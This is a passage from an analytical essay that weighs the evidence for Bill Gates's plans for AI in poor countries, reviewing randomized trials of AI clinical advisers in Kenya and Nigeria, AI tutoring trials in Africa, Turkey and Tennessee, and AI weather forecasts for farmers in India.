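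UNDP finds that AI often strengthens institutions that already work well and amplifies the weaknesses of those that don't, which can widen existing gaps. About 2.2 billion people are still offline and can't use most of these tools. For countries that do adopt AI, UNDP worries about "inclusion on unequal terms", in which a public service comes to depend on software built for another country's language, data and rules. A December 2025 report from its Asia-Pacific office, *The Next Great Divergence*, warned that AI could end the long period in which poorer countries were catching up with richer ones. CSIS's *An Open Door* described a growing divide between the United States, China and Europe on one side and everyone else on the other.

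This evidence partly supports both the critics and Gates. If countries with weak institutions get less from AI, rushing tools into them may achieve little or make things worse. But if richer countries pull ahead by using AI, poorer countries also lose by staying out, as Gates argued at Butaro. UNDP recommends starting with the data systems, staff skills and rules that a tool needs, and building the tool into a service that already works. India's farm advisory services, which sent AI weather forecasts through channels that farmers already trusted, are a good model.

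### Gates's own financial interests

Gates disclosed in his August essay that he has financial ties to technology companies and pledged that any profits from them would go to the foundation. The pledge is believable because he had already promised to give away nearly all of his fortune by 2045, so he is unlikely to be promoting AI in Africa to make himself richer.

African clinics are also a tiny market. Even if all of Horizon1000's $50 million went to OpenAI, it would come to about $17 million a year, which is trivial for a company of its size. The companies may gain more from the publicity, since stories about AI saving children in Rwanda make it harder for politicians to regulate the industry and may make the public more willing to accept the risks. But Gates also wants compulsory safety checks and a tax on tokens, which would cost AI companies far more than they could earn from African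 clinics.

The pledge is unlikely to satisfy critics such as Shaffer and colleagues, because they object mainly to the foundation's power to choose the remedy. Money given to the foundation adds to a budget that Gates helps to direct, and the foundation's income would still rise with the value of technology companies. Gates could also be biased without wanting a profit, because he made his fortune from software and may overrate what it can do.

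The foundation also pays some of the people who report on its work. Semafor, which published Adegoke's article, discloses that the foundation supports one of its series, though the article raised doubts about the AI programme. Protection would be stronger if governments chose the supplier through open competition and if evaluators' future funding didn't depend on the foundation liking their results.

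## What trials in clinics have found

Researchers have now run several studies of AI tools in African and Asian clinics, though critics of early deployment complain that nobody has shown the tools to work in poor countries. The Gates Foundation paid for some of the most important studies. The software usually improved what health workers wrote in patients' records, but there is much less evidence that it improved patient outcomes.

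### A second pair of eyes in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, which handle more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of training and a year of supervised practice. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool Penda built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

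AI Consult checks the clinical officer's notes without being asked. Whenever she moves on from an important box, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes so far to the model, along with a summary of the relevant treatment guidelines. About three seconds later, it shows one of three colours. Green means no concern. Yellow rings a bell that she can ignore. Red opens a window that she must acknowledge before she goes on, though she still makes the decision.

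Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, described treating a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold in WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). A yellow box in the tool prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast, and she heard a whoosh through her stethoscope. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said the boy would otherwise have gone home.

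Between January and April 2025, Penda switched the tool on for half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, chosen at random. Nearly 40,000 visits took place. OpenAI recruited 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. During the main seven weeks of the study, they found fewer errors of every kind in the AI group:

| Type of error | Fall with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
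|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that the doctors found a treatment error in about 57 percent of visits without the tool and about 49 percent with it, so errors remained common despite the improvement.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. In the AI group, 3.8 percent said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39 percent of patients answered.

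Staff reported one death in each group. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician without the tool. AI Consult was running silently in the background and had raised several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. In the group with the tool, a baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. The software had recommended oxygen, but this was in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen. Penda's reviewers thought both deaths might have been preventable, and they found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm.

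There are several reasons to be careful with these results. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only a little more often than chance would predict. The benefit also depended heavily on management. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4 percent, which could be chance. Penda then coached its staff, appointed a champion in each clinic and showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40 percent to 20 percent. A clinic that installed the software without this effort might benefit very little.

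The tool did not save time either. The median visit took 16.4 minutes in the AI group and 13 minutes in the other. Gates has said that AI could make a typical clinic visit about twice as fast.

### The randomized trial that followed

The Nairobi study randomly assigned clinicians but gave weak evidence about patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, describes a second trial designed to address that gap. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

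The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and analysed 9,347. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each was in. Six Kenyan family doctors then decided which patients had a "treatment failure", such as coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, or dying.

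Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) in the comparison group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI. The plausible range ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial could not show that the tool helped.

WEMU reported the 23 percent figure as a decrease in failures, but the raw count of failures was slightly higher with AI. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because patients were so unevenly spread. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. The adjusted figure is the better estimate here, but the apparent benefit comes entirely from the adjustment.

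Reviewers of the records were considerably more likely to approve of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes when the clinician had AI. But the researchers found no clear improvement in antibiotic use for fever, malaria prescriptions, treatment of high blood pressure or referral of malnourished children.

One reason may be that clinicians often did not follow the advice. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92 percent of them mostly or fully safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20 percent of the alerts fully and 57 percent partly, and ignored 23 percent. The panel thought the clinicians' choice was justified in only 28 percent of cases. The researchers had added no incentives to use the tool, and better training might produce a larger effect.

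About 4 percent of the red alerts were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. At the end of the earlier study, 35 percent of visits in the AI group still triggered a red alert. If both rates held across the 400,000 visits Penda handles each year, clinicians would see unsafe or inappropriate red alerts in nearly 6,000 of them.

Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, said in a release from the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre that AI can be "integrated safely into real clinical workflows". The independent reviewers linked none of the 27 hospital admissions or six deaths to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues warn in the paper that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the tool was outside its remit, so the trial was the main safety check.

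The result might be different elsewhere. Penda audits its clinicians regularly, and in 2019 and 2020 it introduced simpler software without AI. Together with other reforms, that software raised compliance with guidelines from 40 percent to over 90 percent. A rural government clinic would have more room to improve, but it might not have electronic records for the AI to read. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one would probably give better advice, though that would help only if clinicians acted on it.

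The researchers submitted their paper in December 2025, and the journal accepted it in June 2026. The foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000 in January 2026, so the foundation committed to a much larger rollout before the public could see that its own trial had found no clear benefit to patients.

### Doctors who read the notes and doctors who saw the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study in two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, gives a good reason to doubt ratings based on records alone. The study had funding from the Gates Foundation and the World Bank.

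Each of 660 patients first saw a community health worker, who wrote a care plan and revised it after a language model commented on it. A doctor then examined the patient independently and provided the treatment, so the AI's advice never affected anyone's care. Later the doctor rated both versions of the health worker's plan without being told which was which.

The health workers liked the tool. They said it helped them provide better care in 95 percent of cases, and they changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients. Three senior doctors who reviewed a sample of the records also preferred the revised plans. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw almost no difference:

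| Who judged the plans | Patients | Plans with an error before AI | Plans with an error after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior doctors reading the records | 59 | 63% | 48% |
| Clinic doctors who had seen the same patients | 59 | 93% | 90% |
| Clinic doctors, main sample | 450 | 64% | 63% |

Only the first of these changes is larger than chance could explain. The researchers picked the 59 patients partly because the clinic doctors thought these patients' original plans were especially harmful, which is why the error rate in the second row is so high.

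The record contains only what the health worker asked and wrote down. If she missed a symptom, neither the AI nor the reviewer has that information, and a well-argued plan can still look right. The senior doctors may still have been correct in some cases. They credited the AI with prompting treatment of high blood pressure, which the clinic doctors may have undervalued because it wasn't why the patient had come.

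Laboratory tests, used as an independent check, showed little benefit from the AI. The researchers tested patients with relevant symptoms for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection. On the AI's advice, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which saved some money. They also added 27 anaemia tests, of which one was positive. Among all the adults screened because of their symptoms, 11 percent had anaemia, so the AI picked patients for testing less well than a simple checklist. The number of cases found did not rise significantly.

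In one case the tool made a plan worse. Its advice was to confirm that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker removed the test from her plan and kept the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria, so the drug would have been right by luck, but the same mistake would have given a patient without malaria an unnecessary drug.

The study also tested whether a human can filter out bad advice, the main protection Gates offers. The model made nearly four suggestions per patient. About 53 percent would have brought the plan closer to the clinic doctor's, and 35 percent would have taken it further away. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58 percent of those were helpful, only slightly better than if they had chosen at random.

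The study was small, with 21 health workers, and took place in the dry season, when malaria is rare. It used the clinic doctor as the standard, and doctors make mistakes too. But Abaluck and colleagues also cite a large Nigerian trial by Edward Okeke, who found that posting one extra doctor to a public clinic significantly improved care and patients' outcomes. No one has yet shown similar gains from an AI adviser in a poor country.

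### Better answers on paper in Rwanda and Pakistan

The most impressive results come from tests with written cases. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. The Gates Foundation funded the work, according to The Borgen Project. Five language models answered the questions, and so did local doctors and nurses. Experts scored about 500 answers on 11 measures, including accuracy and knowledge of local conditions.

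Every model outscored the doctors and nurses. Google's Gemini-2 scored 0.83 points higher than the doctors on a five-point scale, and the models' scores fell by only 0.15 points on average when they worked in Kinyarwanda. An answer from a model cost less than half a cent, while a doctor's cost $5.43.

The experts seem to have liked the models' long, organised answers, whereas the clinicians wrote briefly and lost marks for leaving things out. A health worker visiting a patient at home might prefer a shorter answer. The study also used single questions with no follow-up and involved no patients.

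Rutunda and colleagues point out that if each of Rwanda's 60,000 community health workers asked the AI one question every working day, having experts check the answers would cost more than $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what the researchers paid. That is about 200 times the cost of the AI's answers, which would be about $66,000. A ministry running a national programme would therefore have to check only a sample or trust software to do the checking.

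In Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) ran a randomized trial with 58 doctors. LUMS reports that those who used GPT-4o scored 71 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 43 percent for those with conventional resources. All of the doctors had first been trained in AI, according to the preprint *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*.

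A second Pakistani trial tested how errors in AI advice affect doctors' diagnoses. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training each diagnosed six written cases. Half received ChatGPT's normal advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The doctors could ignore the advice and use other resources, but those given the flawed advice scored 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those given the normal advice.

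Since only half the cases contained errors, the doctors probably lost more than 20 points on those cases. The trial shows that training and a free choice were not enough to protect them. It had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that doctors with a faulty assistant do worse than doctors working alone. A community health worker in Rwanda has far less medical knowledge than these doctors had, and so has less to check an assistant's advice against.

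### Older tools that do one job

Medical AI that reads images has a longer record than language models, and some of its results are clearer. In a Wellcome-funded randomized trial published in 2021, Peter MacPherson and colleagues studied 1,462 adults who came to a clinic in Blantyre, Malawi, with a cough. Patients received usual care, usual care plus an HIV test, or usual care plus an HIV test and a chest X-ray that software scored for signs of tuberculosis. Those with a suspicious X-ray had a sputum test.

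Within eight weeks, 15 of 497 patients in the X-ray group had started tuberculosis treatment, compared with 5 of 473 under usual care. The median wait for treatment was one day in the X-ray group and 11 days under usual care. Some of the improvement may have come from the HIV testing, since patients who had only that waited six days. This is still stronger evidence than a reviewer's opinion of the notes, because more sick people got the right drug sooner. The trial was much too small to measure an effect on deaths.

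Ultrasound research is at an earlier stage. In a study published in 2024, with Gates Foundation funding, Jeffrey Stringer and colleagues had people with no ultrasound training sweep a cheap probe across the bellies of 400 pregnant women in Zambia and the United States. Software estimated the age of the pregnancy with an average error of 3.2 days, compared with 3.0 days for trained staff using expensive machines. A midwife who knows how far along a pregnancy is can tell premature labour from normal labour. The researchers did not test whether more babies survived.

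In India, a team led by Aditya Mate worked with ARMMAN, a maternal health charity that sends mothers recorded advice by phone. Many mothers stop listening, and staff can call only some of them. The team randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups and used AI to choose whom to call in one of them. Using AI cut the loss of listeners by about 30 percent compared with the usual approach. This makes good use of scarce staff, but more listening does not necessarily mean healthier babies.

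These tools have a narrow task, and a health worker can see immediately what to do with the result. AI Consult comments on all kinds of complaints, such as coughs and rashes, so its effects are spread over many conditions and are harder to detect.

### Why fewer errors don't add up to fewer deaths

None of the studies described so far found a fall in deaths, though researchers in Taiwan found one with an older kind of AI. Their software read heart tracings from 15,965 hospital patients and warned doctors about those at high risk. Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of patients died in the group with warnings, compared with 4.3 percent in the group without. But Taiwan is rich, its hospitals had specialists ready to respond, and the patients were much sicker than people who walk into a clinic with a cough.

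Most patients at a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, even if they are wrongly given an antibiotic for a cold. Korom and colleagues estimated that AI Consult would prevent about 29,000 treatment errors a year if all of Penda's clinicians used it. In the later trial, six of about 9,700 patients died. At that rate, Penda's 400,000 visits a year would be followed by about 240 deaths within two weeks. If the tool prevented a fifth of those deaths, it would save about 48 people a year, or one for every 600 or so treatment errors prevented.

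It is very hard to prove an effect that small. A common rule of thumb gives the number of patients needed in each group of a trial:

*n ≈ 16 × p / d²*

Here *p* is the average rate of the outcome across the two groups and *d* is the difference the researchers hope to find. A trial of this size has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. If the tool cuts deaths by a fifth, from 0.06 percent to 0.048 percent, then *p* is 0.00054, *d* is 0.00012, and each group needs about 600,000 patients.

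The reason is random variation. With 600,000 patients in each group, about 360 would die without the tool and 288 with it. Chance could easily move each number by 20 or so, but it would rarely produce a gap of 72. With only 4,700 patients in each group, as in Kenya, we would expect about three deaths without the tool and just over two with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Patients of the same clinician also tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. The Kenyan researchers allowed for this by increasing their sample by half, and the table includes the same increase.

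| Outcome | Rate without the tool | Fall caused by the tool | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure (the trial's own assumption) | 2% | Half | About 7,000 |
| Treatment failure | 2% | A fifth | About 53,000 |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.37% | A fifth | About 290,000 |
| Death | 0.06% | A fifth | About 1.8 million |
| Death on a ward for very sick children (illustration) | 10% | A fifth | About 10,000 |

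The Kenya trial was too small because the researchers planned for a tool that would halve treatment failures (first row), which was very optimistic. They aimed for 9,000 patients to allow for dropouts. Bilal Mateen of PATH, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference. The team considered extending the trial but decided against it because of the cost and logistics.

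The last row suggests a cheaper test. Researchers could try AI where death is common, such as hospital wards for newborns or children with severe pneumonia, and would need no more patients than the Kenyan trial. The result would not apply directly to village clinics, but it would show whether better advice can save lives.

A very large rollout could also answer the question. If 1,000 clinics each saw 40 patients a day, they would see 1.8 million in about 45 working days. Randomizing which clinics start first would require more patients than the table shows, because clinics differ more than clinicians do. Researchers would also have to find out which patients had died. But even a year-long trial would be quick compared with the usual schedule for a vaccine.

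Researchers could instead measure outcomes more common than death, but those that are easy to measure can be misleading. At Penda, 12 percent of patients who received only appropriate drugs sought care elsewhere, compared with 8 percent of those who received an inappropriate one. Patients were probably more satisfied when they got the antibiotic they wanted. In the randomized trial, patients were equally satisfied with and without AI.

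### A cheap tool without proof

A supporter of Gates could reply that AI Consult is cheap enough not to need proof of a large benefit. Agweyu and colleagues found that the model cost 4 cents per patient. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents per patient lower with AI, which would more than cover that cost. Across Penda's 400,000 visits, the model would cost $16,000 a year, or about $330 per life if it saved 48 lives. If it prevented only one death in 50, it would still cost around $3,300 per life, close to what the most cost-effective charities achieve.

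This is a good argument, but the 4 cents covers only the model. Clinics also need computers, electronic records and people to coach the staff. If visits took 3.4 minutes longer, as in the first study, Penda would lose about 22,700 hours of clinicians' time a year, the equivalent of 11 full-time staff. In the randomized trial the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the loss may be close to zero. The difference matters a lot where staff are scarce.

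The argument also depends on the tool doing some good on average. The Nairobi results make that likely, though the Kano results make it less certain. A tool that adds useless tests and occasionally misleads a tired nurse could have no net benefit, or do a little harm.

All of these studies tested AI that helps a health worker or a doctor. None tested the free virtual doctor Gates described in Doha, which would have to work for people who have neither. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* announced a somewhat closer trial, of a phone line that connects rural health workers to generative AI. Helping a patient on her own would be harder, because no clinician would be there to examine her. When AI Consult flagged the baby's fast pulse in Nairobi, a clinician had already measured it, and she knew what the whoosh in his chest meant.

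## What trials in classrooms and on farms have found

A clinic trial can need more than a million patients to detect a fall in deaths, while a school trial needs far fewer pupils because every one of them can be tested. Researchers therefore have more evidence on Gates's hopes for tutoring than on his hopes for clinics, and the results are better. Chatbot tutors raised test scores in randomized trials in Nigeria, Ghana and Sierra Leone. AI has reached many more people on farms, but researchers have rarely checked whether those people earned more.

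The school trials used different tests, so researchers compare their results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.25 SD moves a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The median education trial in low- and middle-income countries raised scores by 0.10 SD, according to a review that De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) cite in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*.

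### After-school English in Nigeria

In June and July 2024, De Simone and colleagues tested a World Bank programme in nine public secondary schools in Benin City. They chose participants by lottery from pupils who had volunteered. The pupils, aged about 15, came to the computer lab twice a week for six weeks and worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on GPT-4. A teacher gave them a prepared prompt for making the chatbot tutor them on a topic from the national curriculum, then walked around keeping them on task.

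The winners scored 0.24 SD higher in English than the losers, and 0.21 SD higher on the school's own English exam, which covered much more than the sessions had. The English result is fairer than the World Bank's headline figure of 0.31 SD, because the test behind that figure included questions about AI and digital skills, which the winners had just spent six weeks practising.

De Simone and colleagues equate these gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, a review on the forum LessWrong, traces such claims to an estimate that pupils in poorer countries gain only 0.15 to 0.21 SD in a school year. Six weeks of tutoring can match a year and a half of school partly because pupils learn so little in a normal year. De Simone and colleagues also project that a full year of sessions would add 1.2 to 2.2 SD, assuming that every session helps as much as the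 one before. That is hard to believe, since good human tutoring adds about 0.3 SD.

The trial has three weaknesses:

- Only 64 percent of the winners and 50 percent of the losers took the final test. The effect stayed positive when the researchers allowed for the worst plausible pattern of dropout, but a gap that large is uncomfortable.
- One large school accounts for much of the result. Without it, the effect on the whole test falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD, which could just about be chance.
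- The losers got no after-school class at all. The winners had up to 18 extra hours of supervised English, so the trial can't separate the chatbot from the extra time. De Simone and colleagues doubt that time alone explains the gain, because human tutoring does little in large groups.

In a World Bank review, San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the paper's code and reproduced every result. The pilot cost about $48 per pupil, and each additional pupil would cost about $9.

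### A maths tutor on WhatsApp in Ghana

Rori is a maths tutor that pupils use through WhatsApp on a basic phone. It has more than 500 short lessons and gives pupils who get stuck a hint before a worked solution. In *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024) tested it in 11 schools run by Rising Academies, the network that built it. Pupils in five schools used Rori for an hour a week during study hall, and pupils in the other six did not.

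After about eight months, the Rori pupils had gained 5.1 points on a 35-question test, and the others had gained 2.1. The difference is 0.36 standard deviations, the largest effect in any of these trials. Rori's running cost was about $5 per pupil a year.

The estimated effect of Rori is also less certain than it looks. The researchers assigned whole schools to use Rori or not, but analysed the results as if they had assigned each pupil separately. Pupils in one school share teachers and neighbourhoods, so 477 pupils in 11 schools provide much less information than 477 pupils chosen one by one. Some of the same researchers later estimated, in the AEA RCT Registry's *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in poor resource settings* (2024), that 9 percent of the variation in scores lies between groups. A rough correction using that figure gives a plausible range of about zero to 0.7 SD. Dropout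 was uneven here too, with 30 percent of the Rori pupils missing the second test compared with 20 percent of the others, and those who left had started with lower scores.

The registry entry also describes "rigorous oversight" of the first trial, with frequent monitoring visits. The follow-up study moved into government schools to test whether Rori works without them, but no results had been posted. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes a full trial planned for 45 schools and about 8,100 pupils. The full trial's results will matter more than the first trial's, because most Ghanaian pupils attend schools without such close monitoring.

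### When the chatbot gives the answer away

Gates wants an AI tutor to protect "productive struggle", the effort that builds understanding. An experiment at a large Turkish high school shows why. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), whose study appeared in the journal PNAS in 2025, divided about 50 maths classes into three groups. In four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised on set problems, and then everyone took an exam with no help. Only the practice differed:

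- One group had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.
- Another had a tutor running on the same model. Its instructions included the correct solution and common mistakes for each problem, and told it to give hints without revealing the answer.
- The third had only textbooks and notes.

During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than the textbook group, and those with the tutor scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, the ordinary-chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than the textbook group, or about 0.19 standard deviations. The tutor group scored 0.01 standard deviations lower, which is indistinguishable from zero.

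When the researchers asked the chatbot "What is the answer?", it was right only about half the time. But an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, concluded that these errors were not the main cause of the harm. Pupils used the chatbot as a "crutch", so they didn't practise the steps they would need in the exam. Those with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better when they hadn't. Health workers in Kano were similarly sure that an AI adviser had helped them. Surveys of user satisfaction are therefore poor evidence of benefit in either field.

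A carefully designed AI tutor prevented the harm in Turkey, but pupils learned no more with it than with a textbook. The Nigerian pupils, who also used GPT-4 with tutoring prompts, gained 0.24 standard deviations compared with classmates who had no session. Much of the difference probably comes from what the pupils were compared with. AI tutoring looks best when the alternative is no extra help, as it usually is in the places Gates has in mind.

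Students sometimes learn more, though, when they can get help from the start. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they prepared for a paid test. The tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who could use it from the start did significantly better than those who had to read on their own first. These adults had money at stake, so they had more reason to learn from the tutor, and less reason to copy from it, than a 15-year-old with homework due the next day.

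### In ordinary lessons, with a teacher

The trial in Sierra Leone is the strongest so far in a poor country. A team from Google and the education company Fab AI reported it in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). The team randomly assigned 48 maths classes in 12 schools, with 1,763 pupils, to ordinary lessons or to lessons that used a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini about half the time. The teacher set the goal, pupils worked in pairs, and the teacher then led a discussion and summed up. The sessions replaced normal lessons, so extra teaching time can't explain the result, though it might in Nigeria.

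After eight weeks, the Gemini classes were 0.26 standard deviations ahead. With only 48 classes, the plausible range is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Google has an interest in the result, but it hired a separate organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and run the tests. The Gates Foundation helped pay for the trial, according to a footnote in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026). Dropout was modest. The AEA RCT Registry lists 1,637 pupils at the final test and reports no link between dropping out and which group a pupil was in.

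Pupils who started with stronger maths gained more. The researchers' figures imply that a pupil who started one SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, and one who started one SD below gained about 0.06. The Nigerian trial found the same pattern, and pupils from better-off homes also gained more there. Gates wants AI to help the children who are furthest behind, but these tools have so far helped them least. Google's team suspects that weak reading and unfamiliarity with computers limit these children's gains.

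A second trial of the same tool, in India, will test whether the result holds elsewhere. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Valdes Aspillaga et al., 2025) registered a plan for about 4,150 pupils in a private school network, with field staff in the schools every day. The trial had posted no results, and good results would be weak evidence of how the tool would perform in a village school.

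### When pupils ignore the tutor

The longest trial, reported in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee, in the United States, for two years. Pupils who were behind in maths used Khan Academy's practice software with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in sessions they already had to attend. Like the tutors Gates describes, Khanmigo asks questions instead of giving answers.

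Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, about what earlier research would predict from the same software without AI. This may be because pupils made little use of the AI. Nearly every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested question. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, emphasises the 0.14 SD estimated for a full year of active participation in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, but that gain is also ordinary for maths software.

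Pupils readily use a chatbot that gives them answers but may learn less from it, and they can ignore one that makes them think. Teachers in Nigeria and Sierra Leone largely solved this problem by building lessons around conversations with the chatbot. In Sierra Leone, 69 percent of pupils reached the planned 12 hours of use, and only 5 percent of conversations were mainly attempts to get an answer.

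| Trial | Compared with | Effect on scores (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana: Rori on WhatsApp, 8 months | Study hall without Rori | +0.36 |
| Sierra Leone: Gemini in half of maths lessons, 8 weeks | Ordinary lessons | +0.26 |
| Nigeria: after-school Copilot, 6 weeks | No after-school class | +0.24 (English) |
| University students: AI tutor | Textbook only | +0.23 |
| Tennessee: Khan Academy with Khanmigo, per year | Usual remedial maths | +0.06 to +0.08 |
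| Turkey: tutor that gives hints, 4 sessions | Practice with textbook | −0.01 |
| Turkey: ordinary chatbot, 4 sessions | Practice with textbook | −0.19 |

Older software without a chatbot has done just as well. De Simone and colleagues cite an Indian after-school programme whose adaptive exercises raised maths scores by 0.37 SD and Hindi scores by 0.23 SD in four and a half months. Chatbots may be cheaper to introduce, since nobody has to write thousands of graded questions first, but no trial in a poor country has compared the two directly.

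### What this means for Gates's tutor

These results support Gates's hope for tutoring better than the clinic trials support his hope for medical advice. But he started from a shortage of teachers, and in the African trials a teacher was in the room. The trials therefore suggest that a chatbot can usefully improve a lesson, not that it can replace a missing teacher. Rori came closest to working alone, since teachers were there mainly to fix technical problems, but its result is the least certain of the three. None of the African trials tested pupils again months later to see whether the gains lasted.

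AI could also help teachers directly. The reading test that the foundation developed with Wadhwani AI takes two minutes per child, and the foundation's Ankur Vora said six million children in two Indian states had benefited, according to Digital Watch. At five paise per test, testing all of them once would cost around $3,500. The six million figure doesn't show whether the children learned more, but the test could help schools group children by what they can do instead of by age, a method that raised learning by 0.28 SD in research cited by Henkel and colleagues.

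Teachers can misuse AI as well. For a draft titled "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching", Alp Sungu, one of the researchers in the Turkish pupil experiment, followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in a chain of Turkish private schools. He told FutureEd that teachers may be using AI "as a replacement with very minimal interaction", and that its output is then not good enough.

Vota (2026), in *Brazil Tested EduTech AI in Schools Before Buying. Will Gates?*, contrasts the foundation with Brazil, where economists randomly chose which of 178 public schools got software that marks essays. Essay scores rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, and adding human markers brought no further gain. The contrast is a little unfair, since the foundation helped pay for the Sierra Leone trial. But its education money, about $400 million, would pay for many trials of that size. Useful trials would now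 compare designs, test weak readers, and measure the results again a year later.

### How AI forecasts the weather

The best-supported use of AI on farms is probably weather forecasting, which has little to do with chatbots. A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. The calculation has to advance in short steps or it goes wrong. The main model at ECMWF, the European weather centre, has advanced about seven and a half minutes at a time, so a ten-day forecast has taken about 1,900 steps on a supercomputer.

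An AI model instead learns patterns from past weather. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, published in 2023, on 39 years of global records. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead. Each prediction becomes the starting point for the next, and the 40 steps needed for a ten-day forecast take less than a minute on one specialised chip. GraphCast was more accurate than ECMWF's conventional model on about 90 percent of the measures its developers checked. In February 2025, ECMWF began running its own AI model alongside the conventional one, and it says each AI forecast uses about a thousandth of the energy of a conventional forecast.

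Training an AI weather model costs more than running it, and one institution can do the training for everyone. A weather office in Malawi that could never afford a supercomputer could run the finished model on a single machine. It would still depend on others for data on starting conditions from satellites, balloons and ground stations, and Africa has few ground stations. AI models also tend to smooth out the heavy local downpours that farmers need to know about, because a blurred forecast has a lower average error.

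### Reach, behaviour and income

A forecast or a piece of advice helps a family only if it reaches the farmer, she does something differently because of it, and the change leaves her better off. Announcements usually give the number for reach. Google and the Gates Foundation, for example, have a target of reaching 200 million farmers.

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted about 38 million farmers in 13 states with forecasts of the local start of the monsoon up to four weeks ahead. Farmers who depend on rain need to know when the monsoon will really start, because seed sown after a few early showers can die if the rain then stops. The forecasts combined ECMWF's AI model, a Google model that mixes physics with machine learning, and more than a century of Indian rainfall records. The monsoon started early that year and then stalled for about three weeks, as the forecasts had predicted.

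The government used telephone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar to find out whether the text messages changed what farmers did. Between 31 and 52 percent of the farmers who answered said they had changed their plans, mostly the timing of land preparation and sowing. If farmers everywhere did the same, that would be 12 to 20 million people. But farmers always adjust to the rain, and the surveys had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have changed their plans anyway. The surveys also did not measure income.

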